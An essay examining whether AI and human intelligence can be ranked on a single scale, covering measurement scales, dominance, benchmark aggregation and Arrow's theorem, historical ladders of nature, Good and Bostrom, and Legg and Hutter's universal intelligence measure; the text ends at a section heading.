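# Can machine intelligence be measured on one human scale?

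## What it means to rank minds on one scale

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as translation, planning and mathematical proof. Researchers, companies and journalists commonly describe its progress by whether a system is below, at or above human level. The field's standard terms follow the same pattern. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, sometimes better than any person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one far more capable than that. In order, these terms form a line with humans marked on it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it, arguing that any weighting of abilities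 into one number is arbitrary.

Before anyone can judge that dispute, the picture needs taking apart, because "human level" covers several claims at once.

### Four claims

Someone who places an AI system below, at or above human level may be relying on any of these:

1. Of any two minds, one is more intelligent than the other, or they are level (comparability).
2. The gaps in that ranking mean something, so that one system can be slightly or vastly ahead of another (distance).
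3. "Human" marks a point on the ranking (the human point).
4. AI progress must pass through that point on its way up (passage).

A person can accept some of these claims and deny others. Judges may rank ten essays without any view on how much better the best is than the runner-up, which gives comparability without distance. Everyone has a height in centimeters, but human height is a range with an average, so even a good scale can lack a single human point. Someone who doubts that all minds can be placed in one ranking may still think that a machine could one day beat every person at everything.

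Passage is the easiest of the four to misread. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to climbing a mountain, where nobody reaches the summit without passing the three-quarter mark. If a machine's overall intelligence rises smoothly from below the human value to above it, the two must be equal at some moment. But if one generation of systems falls short of the human value and the next exceeds it, no system ever equals it. On a stronger reading, passage means that machines go through a stage at which they resemble people. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks nobody could tell from a normal human's, and she denies that machines must reach this stage before superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and point out that a machine could match a person overall by being much better at some tasks and much worse at others.

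### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions a ranking can support depend on what its numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only order, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 carry the same information as 1, 2, 100 or any others in the same order. On an interval scale, equal steps also mean equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another.

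Suppose three AI systems score 10, 20 and 40 on some measure of intelligence. On this scale, the second gain is twice as large as the first. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score gives 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, which keeps the order but makes the two gains equal. If the measure is only ordinal, neither set of numbers is more correct, so there is no fact about which gain was larger.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used computers to illustrate the difficulty. The same extra computing power might let a machine work out twice as many square roots in the same time and forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. It is then unclear whether the machine is twice as smart or smarter by a fixed amount.

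Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially has intelligence on its vertical axis, and so presupposes that intelligences have a linear order. Such a graph also presupposes more than an order, because an ordinal scale can be stretched until any rising curve is a straight line, and "doubling" has no meaning without a true zero. Some measures do have a true zero, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is measured in minutes, but whether equal numbers of minutes stand for equal amounts of ability is a further question.

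### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

Two items are comparable if one ranks above the other or they rank level, whatever numbers are attached to them. In a total order every pair is comparable, while in a partial order some pairs are not. A small example with imaginary scores out of 100 shows the difference.

| | Arithmetic | Translation | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
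| System B | 85 | 60 | 70 |
| System C | 40 | 95 | 75 |

System A is better than B at arithmetic and translation and equal to it at route planning. A therefore dominates B, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. C is worse than both A and B at arithmetic but better at the other two tasks, so it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them. Ranking by dominance alone gives a partial order, in which A ranks above B and C is not ranked against either.

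Dominance leaves A and C unranked, which is different from a tie. If they were tied, one more point in arithmetic would put A above C, because the improved A dominates the old A. But C still leads on two of the three tasks, and dominance still doesn't rank the pair.

Averaging can always produce a total order. The averages here are 80 for A, about 72 for B and 70 for C, but computing them requires deciding that a point in arithmetic is worth exactly a point in translation. Dominance doesn't require that decision because it uses only the order of the scores within each column, so an ordinal scale for each task is enough. However, it leaves some pairs unranked, and tends to leave more of them as the list of tasks grows. If we added a fourth task at which B beats A, even A and B would be unranked.

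If we replace System C with a typical adult, System A is neither below, at, nor above human level by dominance.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

In practice, comparisons between machines and people start from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score systems. A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. If a model scores 85% on a benchmark and a group of graduate students scores 78%, the model did better than those students on those tasks. Anyone who concludes that the model is "above human level" also assumes that the tasks represent intelligence in general and that the students represent humanity.

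Definitions of AGI differ considerably. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The article also describes a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal with six levels: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". DeepMind's researchers rated the then-current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini "Emerging", meaning that they match or slightly beat an untrained person across many kinds of mental work. The researchers did not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to establish the human levels for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

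Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, sets a much higher standard, reserving "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The chapter acknowledges that no single person could meet this standard, which compares the system with a large collection of experts working together. It also denies that there is a single human level, because people differ so much from one another and abilities may go together differently in machines. It still uses the graded terms as convenient, if reductive, names for thresholds that matter to society.

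### The ladder of nature

The idea of a single ranking is far older than computers. Aristotle arranged living things by their degree of perfection, with humans highest among the animals, and later writers called the scheme the *scala naturae*, the ladder of nature. Medieval versions ran from rocks through plants and animals to humans, angels and God. The ladder involves comparability and a definite human point. It doesn't involve distances, since a rung is only above or below another, or passage, since Aristotle held the rungs fixed and thought that no creature could climb. It also included the assumption that a higher place meant greater worth, which does not follow from any of the four claims.

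After Darwin, the ladder survived in comparative psychology, the study of behavior and mind across species, as the phylogenetic scale. In 1958 the psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that learning problems could be ordered by difficulty, and that animals' success on them would roughly match their positions on that scale. An evolutionary reading of the scale could also suggest that other species were on their way to becoming more like us.

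In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to ranking species on one scale, arguing that living species are not stages of one another. Dewey (2007), in a psychology textbook, explains the objection with the series rat, cat, monkey, human. No cat descended from a rat, and no human from a chimpanzee. Each lineage has evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect the mental capacities of living species to form a smooth progression, in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey like a dull human.

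The objection removes one reason for the ranking, the belief that evolution had arranged species in a single order, but some measured ability might still rank them. The dispute continued after 1969. Replying to later papers by Campbell and Hodos, Gary Greenberg of Wichita State University defended anagenesis, the concept of improvement in the course of evolution, with complexity as a possible sign of progress. He also argued for a modified ladder of "integrative levels", an idea he took from the psychologist T. C. Schneirla. Critics have meanwhile turned to the human point on the scale. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarizes a review of 40 years of research and its criticisms of the field, which are that researchers overvalue human-like abilities and assume that cognitive skills cluster in other animals as they do in people.

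### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of a machine far beyond human intelligence goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

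The definition does not require all minds to be ranked on one scale, because a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity ranks above them all, however they compare with one another. Only the word "far" introduces distance. An intelligence explosion requires more, because each machine must be better than the last, at least at designing machines, and the gap between machines and people must widen.

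Good assumed that human level and ultraintelligence lie close together, and he expressed the distance between them in money. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good granted that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

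Elsewhere in the paper he compared minds on more than one ability. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership, because computers were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people had more imagination. Neither dominates in the sense used above. He also noted an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" That would rank minds by a single physical quantity, though the exclamation mark suggests he did not rely on it much. He was serious about the date, however, and in a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

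### Bostrom's sequence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws the scale as a graph on which a machine's capability rises over time past a series of marks. The lowest is the "human baseline", the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. (The term here means a level of overall ability, not a score on particular tasks as it does in testing.) Higher marks include parity with all of humanity combined and, vastly beyond that, "strong superintelligence". Another mark, "crossover", lies between the human baseline and parity with humanity. After this point, the system's own actions are the main cause of its further improvement. Because crossover is defined by who does the improving, its height on the graph depends on how much work other people and machines are putting in.

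Bostrom recognized that one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, noting that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat us at arithmetic. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which comes close to dominance. When he placed the AI of 2014 far below the human baseline, he wrote that this held "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Such a claim can be true without a single correct scale, provided all the reasonable scales agree on the comparison, as they may when one side is ahead almost everywhere.

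Bostrom's account of how quickly machine intelligence could grow requires much more than a ranking of minds. *Superintelligence 6* sets out an equation in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. The reading group's notes treat the equation as true by definition, so the substantive claims are Bostrom's predictions about the two quantities. He expects effort to rise once machines reach human level and recalcitrance probably to fall or hold steady. He concludes that the transition to superintelligence will likely take between minutes and years, though he does not exclude decades or centuries. If recalcitrance falls, the same effort produces a larger gain in intelligence. An ordinal scale only ranks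 minds and does not measure the size of a gain, so the equation presupposes at least an interval scale. The mark for humanity combined also assumes that a civilization belongs on the same axis as a single adult.

In Bostrom's account, the machine reaches "approximate parity" with the human baseline before it goes further, but he does not say that it will then resemble a person. One commenter in the reading group gave the example of a machine that already reads and calculates far faster than people, and whose quality of thinking is the last thing to catch up. By the time that quality equalled a human's, the machine as a whole would already be past human level.

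## Why an overall ranking depends on how abilities are weighted

Dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked, and an average ranks them only after someone has decided how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such decision is the correct one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. Goals and environments come in very many types, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
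3. No list of the types is definitive, and neither is any set of weights for them.
4. A single score for overall intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

The definition is fairly standard. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and the AI researcher François Chollet use similar ones. The definition covers more than puzzle-solving, since picking out objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and reading emotional cues all use information to achieve goals. To show how wide the range of goals and environments is, Chilson and Schwitzgebel list things that people do badly. We can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

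Most of the dispute is about the weights. A researcher could list the types of task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for incompetence at anything important. Her Model X might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They don't construct the two models, so their claim rests on how many choices the researcher has to make. For example, she must decide whether vision belongs under the same heading as verbal puzzles, and whether acquired knowledge counts for more than flexible reasoning about new problems.

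### A machine at 90 and 30

Suppose a machine scores 90 on one ability and 30 on another, while a typical human scores 60 on both. If the first ability gets a share *w* of the total weight and the second gets the rest, the machine's overall score is 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 + 60*w*. The human's score is 60 for any *w*. The machine therefore ranks above the human if *w* is more than one half, ties if it is one half, and ranks below if it is less.

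The ranking from an even split depends on how the tests are set up, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. If the examiners mark the second test out of 200 instead of 100, the machine gets 60 on it and the human 120. Neither's ability has changed, but the machine now ranks higher only if the first ability has more than two thirds of the weight. The way abilities are listed also affects their weight. If the examiners split the second ability into two, with the machine at 30 and the human at 60 on each half, a plain average over the three tests gives the machine 50 and the human 60.

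The ranking also depends on the rule for combining scores. A geometric mean (here the square root of the product of the two scores) penalizes a low score more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights on the original scores, it gives the machine about 52 and the human 60.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The weights affect the ranking so much because AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If they were better at everything, or worse at everything, every weighting would rank AI systems and people in the same order.

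Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that falls well short of normal adults in some respects and far exceeds them in others. As of January 2025, the chatbots she had in mind could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also made up answers and tended to agree with whatever the user believed. Schneider still counts them as general intelligences in the sense that dogs and octopuses are, because they combine material across topics and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. Her wider category of "hyperintelligent" AI includes both savant systems and superintelligent ones.

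She thinks engineers may eventually repair the deficits, but sees no reason for them to weaken a superhuman skill to make a system match the human profile. If they did repair every deficit, the system would match or beat people at every ability, and the choice of weights would no longer affect which ranked higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt this will happen, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. The argument from weights does not establish this prediction about engineering.

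Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the word "savant" because of the stereotype behind it. They instead call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It can be outwardly familiar, by behaving as we do on tasks that take intelligence, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. Familiarity depends on who "we" are, since a hunter-gatherer's intelligence may be less familiar to a Western student than a neighbor's. In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel credited the idea of strange intelligence to Chilson, then his doctoral student, and used the term to mean a combination of serious deficits and superhuman skills.

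A machine that worked by methods completely unlike human ones could still be easy to rank against people, if it beat them at every task.

Familiarity, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel use it, has many components, including speed, mental shortcuts and learned habits. They give no weights for these components, yet they rank dogs as more familiar than octopuses, and AI as stranger than either. Their ranking could still be consistent, because the weights hardly matter if dogs resemble us more than octopuses do in nearly every respect. But someone who ranks intelligences could use the same defense.

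According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki holds that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence on one scale.

### Counting wins instead of adding scores

Comparing models in pairs by how many benchmarks each wins, regardless of margin, avoids trading points on one test against points on another. But it doesn't always produce an overall ranking. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on a coding benchmark, B, C, A on translation and C, A, B on planning. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two benchmarks out of three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters and candidates in 1785.

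Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real cases in results from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They compared models on efficiency as well as accuracy. These are the results for three older models on formal logic, where lower is better for time and length:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
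| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. When the researchers searched through sets of three metrics, they found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking models by their average rank avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others even though neither has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. On high school world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. After Llama-2 was added, GPT-3.5 ranked fourth and Claude-3-Opus fifth. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, so it didn't change their accuracy ranks. But it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of these two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on speed.

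### What Arrow's theorem does and does not prove

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed, while still a graduate student, that these flaws belong to a general problem. His theorem is about combining people's preferences into a collective ranking. With benchmarks in place of voters and models in place of candidates, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out become:

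- The procedure works for any combination of benchmark rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If one model ranks above another on every benchmark, it ranks above it overall.
- No single benchmark always determines which of two models ranks higher whenever it separates them.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.

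With three or more models, no procedure meets all five conditions. Counting wins can produce a cycle, and averaging ranks violates the last condition.

Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that start from rankings. He left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. A weighted average of benchmark scores uses more information than rankings contain, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Such an average can meet versions of all five conditions, but only because someone has already decided how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. Arrow proved that anyone who refuses to compare points across benchmarks has to give up at least one of the five conditions. He did not prove that an overall score is impossible, or that every choice of weights is arbitrary.

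Grades can produce an overall ranking without a full exchange rate between abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that ranks each option by its median grade and, with an odd number of judges, meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Google DeepMind's levels could in principle serve as the grades, so that a system rated "Expert", "Competent" and "Emerging" on three tasks would count as "Competent". This assumes that "Expert" means the same on every task. The weighting also depends on how the tasks are listed, since splitting one task into several can change the median.

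Another option is to drop the first condition, because real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause the problem. If all the metrics nearly agree, for example, majority counting gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested many sets of models and metrics on each MMLU subject, and majority counting was consistent in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It was consistent in every case with three accuracy metrics, and in 81% with one accuracy metric plus time and length.

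These figures are only weak evidence about intelligence. The accuracy metrics differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting an answer can contain and still count as correct, so it is not surprising that they agree. Time and length are closer to measures of resource use than of ability. How often cycles would appear among benchmarks for abilities such as vision, planning and translation depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated.

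One can also settle for a partial order. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, observes that established benchmarking schemes usually aim for a total order despite Arrow's theorem.

### Larger than a human

A container ship is larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions and nobody has agreed on their weights. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a parody built on this kind of example. Dated April 1, it gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. According to one, "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and people vary on all of these. By the same reasoning, any future machine will surely be larger than humans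 on some metrics and smaller on others. In a footnote, the paper concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

The parody shows that the existence of many metrics doesn't imply that no machine could plainly exceed us. It is a weaker objection to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who never say that a superior machine is impossible. They could agree that a container ship is larger than a person and still ask whether AI is more like a lamp post, which is much taller than a person but much thinner. Whether the lamp post is larger depends on the purpose of the comparison, since its length matters most to someone fitting it into a van and its width matters most to someone sheltering from the wind.

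Size can also be measured as a single number, which may not be true of intelligence. Height, width and depth combine into volume by a standard geometric rule, and weight is already a single quantity. Either gives a reasonable way to settle the question about the lamp post, but the parody doesn't show that intelligence has any measure like volume.

The newsletter essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend talk of AGI. It grants that intelligence has many facets and defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than people, which is close to dominance. The essay then concedes that adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything, but argues that this no longer matters much, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. This second argument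 requires humans to win only on the dimensions that give control over the world, not on all of them.

One commenter on the essay expected even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. Such systems might learn to work around their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. If so, AI may never match or exceed people in every ability, even if it comes to exceed them in most of the ways that matter to people.

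### Agreement across reasonable weightings

An evaluator can rank one system above another if it scores higher under every reasonable weighting, and leave the pair unranked otherwise. This standard is less strict than dominance and doesn't require a single correct set of weights.

A machine that scores 90 and 55 against the human's 60 and 60 does not dominate, because it trails by 5 on the second ability. But it leads by 30 on the first, so it ranks higher whenever the first ability has more than a seventh of the weight. (In general, if the machine leads by *a* on the first ability and trails by *b* on the second, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*).) Someone who thinks each ability deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight can therefore rank this machine above the human without choosing exact weights. The ranking of the earlier machine, which scored 90 and 30, remains undecided because its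 threshold of one half falls inside that range.

If every possible weighting counts as reasonable, this test ranks only the pairs that dominance already ranks. It ranks more pairs as the range of weights narrows. Pairs are hard to rank when each side has a large lead in something important, which is the kind of case for which Schneider coined "savant". Even when the order is the same under all reasonable weights, the size of the lead usually varies. The machine at 90 and 55 leads the human by 5.5 points if the first ability has 30% of the weight and by 19.5 if it has 70%. So a machine can be above human level under all reasonable weights, while whether it is far above depends on the weights chosen.

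The word "reasonable" does bring back the arbitrariness in borderline cases. Leaving echolocation off the list, for example, gives it no weight, which favors humans over dolphins. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a judgment of this kind themselves when they say that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are probably right, and this limits their claim about Model X and Model Y. Two plausible models may always give different numbers, but they will rank some pairs of systems in the same order.

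### When a purpose fixes the weights

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. No weighting of bread against train tickets is the correct one, so they weight thousands of goods by how much households spend on them. The resulting index tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases, and it doesn't need to measure a price level independent of what people buy. Weights chosen this way may be debatable, but they are not arbitrary, because they follow from what the index is meant to track.

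Abilities can be weighted in the same way. A company that needs the first ability for 80% of a job and the second for 20% would combine the machine's scores of 90 and 30 into 78. The human would get 60, so the company would have good reason to prefer the machine. A company with the opposite needs would give the machine 42 and rightly prefer the human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Both rankings are correct, but neither establishes which of the two is more intelligent overall.

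A weighted sum may also be unsuitable for some purposes. An airline would not hire a pilot who lands badly, however well the pilot navigates. Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure that uses priorities only if no model beats all the others by majority counting. In that case, the procedure shortlists the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. The user then chooses from the shortlist according to the application, for instance by taking the most accurate model.

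OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work", which suggests that the weights for AI as a whole might come from the economic value of tasks. This would make the scale less arbitrary but also less stable. If machines make a task very cheap, its share of economic value can fall, and a system's overall score could then drop without any loss of ability.

So a purpose can justify a ranking, but people usually claim that a machine has reached human level without specifying one. That claim would be easier to defend for an uneven system if intelligence were a real quantity that tests measure imperfectly. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view intelligence realism. For a realist, Model X and Model Y are like two poor thermometers, whose disagreement doesn't make temperature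 arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a measurable general ability underlying many kinds of performance would partly answer their argument, but they doubt that one exists. This part of their argument depends on evidence about how abilities correlate.

The opposing view, pluralism, holds that intelligence consists of many capacities that no universal standard can compare. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every way of thinking that suits its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid most of this problem because their definition still allows one system to be better than another at a given goal, or to succeed over a wider range.

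Legg and Hutter turned their own version of this definition into a formula, which Oldenburg and colleagues present as an example of realism:

Υ(π) = Σ *w*<sub>μ</sub> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is how well an agent π does in environment μ, *w*<sub>μ</sub> is the weight of that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept nearly everything in this formula except the claim that one particular set of weights is right. To answer them, a realist has to explain where the weights come from without appealing to what humans happen to be good at.

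## Whether simplicity can replace humans as the reference

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes its weights from the theory of computation. An environment counts for more if a shorter computer program can describe it, whether or not people do well in it. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and that would not depend on the test designer's culture or species.

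### The formula

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can. Trainers reward animals in much the same way, because nobody can explain a task to an animal in words. With program length setting the weights, the formula for universal intelligence becomes:

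Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- The agent π is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
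- The weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit.

Imagine only three environments and two agents, a simple learner and a chess program. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| What earns reward | Shortest program | Weight | Learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing one particular button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Alternating between two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
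| Winning at chess | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The learner scores 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.006, or about 0.56, and the chess program scores about 0.21. Being excellent at chess adds less than 0.06 to the program's total. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations. They are less sure where people would rank, but suggest that a person's score might not be high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling input from human senses.

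### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight so that their measure also rewards this preference on average.

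A simple environment is not necessarily easy. An environment could have very complicated observations and still give full reward whatever the agent does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule about what to believe, while the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula determine how much success in each environment counts. The razor supports those weights if agents meet simple environments more often, in the proportions the formula assigns. Legg and Hutter defend the razor as rational, but this doesn't show that agents meet environments in those proportions.

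### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose another reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 3 and 4 bits. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/8 and 1/16 for the button games. The chess program now scores about 0.49 and the learner about 0.19, although neither has changed.

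The usual defense is that the choice of machine matters only "up to a constant". Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. This defense works well for measuring the complexity of long strings, because a fixed number of bits hardly matters in a string of millions. It also works for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's idealized predictor, which weights hypotheses by program length, makes only a fixed number of extra errors on the wrong machine, however long the sequence.

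The defense fails for intelligence scores. Changing a program's length by a constant multiplies its environment's weight by a constant factor. When the program for chess became 3 bits shorter, the weight of chess rose eightfold, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Experience may not correct the problem either. A predictor sees the next symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions make a harmless action look disastrous, it may never try the action and discover the mistake.

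Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much optimality can depend on the choice of reference machine. Each reference machine yields a different universal mixture ξ, which gives every environment in the class some positive weight. An agent is ξ-optimal if no other agent can expect more reward under ξ. Hutter calls such an agent AIXI. Their central theorem is that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that π(*h*) is the only ξ′-optimal action after any history *h* that is consistent with π and in which π's expected value under ξ is still above ε.

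The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after it deviates. Leike and Hutter give this environment half the total weight and scale the original mixture down to ε/2. Under the resulting mixture, ξ′, the expected reward for deviating is less than ε, so the best agent keeps following π as long as the expected reward for doing so is greater than ε. They call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the threat of zero reward keeps the agent following an arbitrary rule.

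Two consequences for the intelligence score follow the same pattern:

- For any ξ-optimal agent and any ε > 0, some ξ′ gives that agent a score of at most ε, while the best possible score under ξ′ is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, some ξ′ gives π a score within ε of the best possible.

So on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing is almost as intelligent as any agent can be.

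Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. Requiring that a machine can simulate an ordinary one with few extra bits would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 10 when ε is 0.001. We could also require that the ordinary machine can simulate the other with few extra bits, but then we must already know which machines are ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid this by finding which machines other machines simulate most easily, but the calculation has no stable solution.

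The theorem leaves open whether two everyday programming languages would rank real agents very differently. That is partly a question for experiment.

### Testing agents on random programs

No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, run each one as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. A given short program is more likely to be generated than a given long one, so the average already gives simpler environments more weight. They discard programs that run too long. They run each of the others twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

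In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, the other agents kept the same order, but MC-AIXI did worse because it learned slowly. Trial length is therefore another choice that can affect the ranking.

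Small changes to the language made no qualitative difference, which is some evidence against the worst fears about reference machines. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic language, and they acknowledge that others need testing. They note that a language built around lists would favor agents good with lists, and one built around logic would favor agents good at logical rules. Their agents were also all fairly similar, so the test was never used to rank very different kinds of mind.

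### One psychometrics for humans, animals and machines

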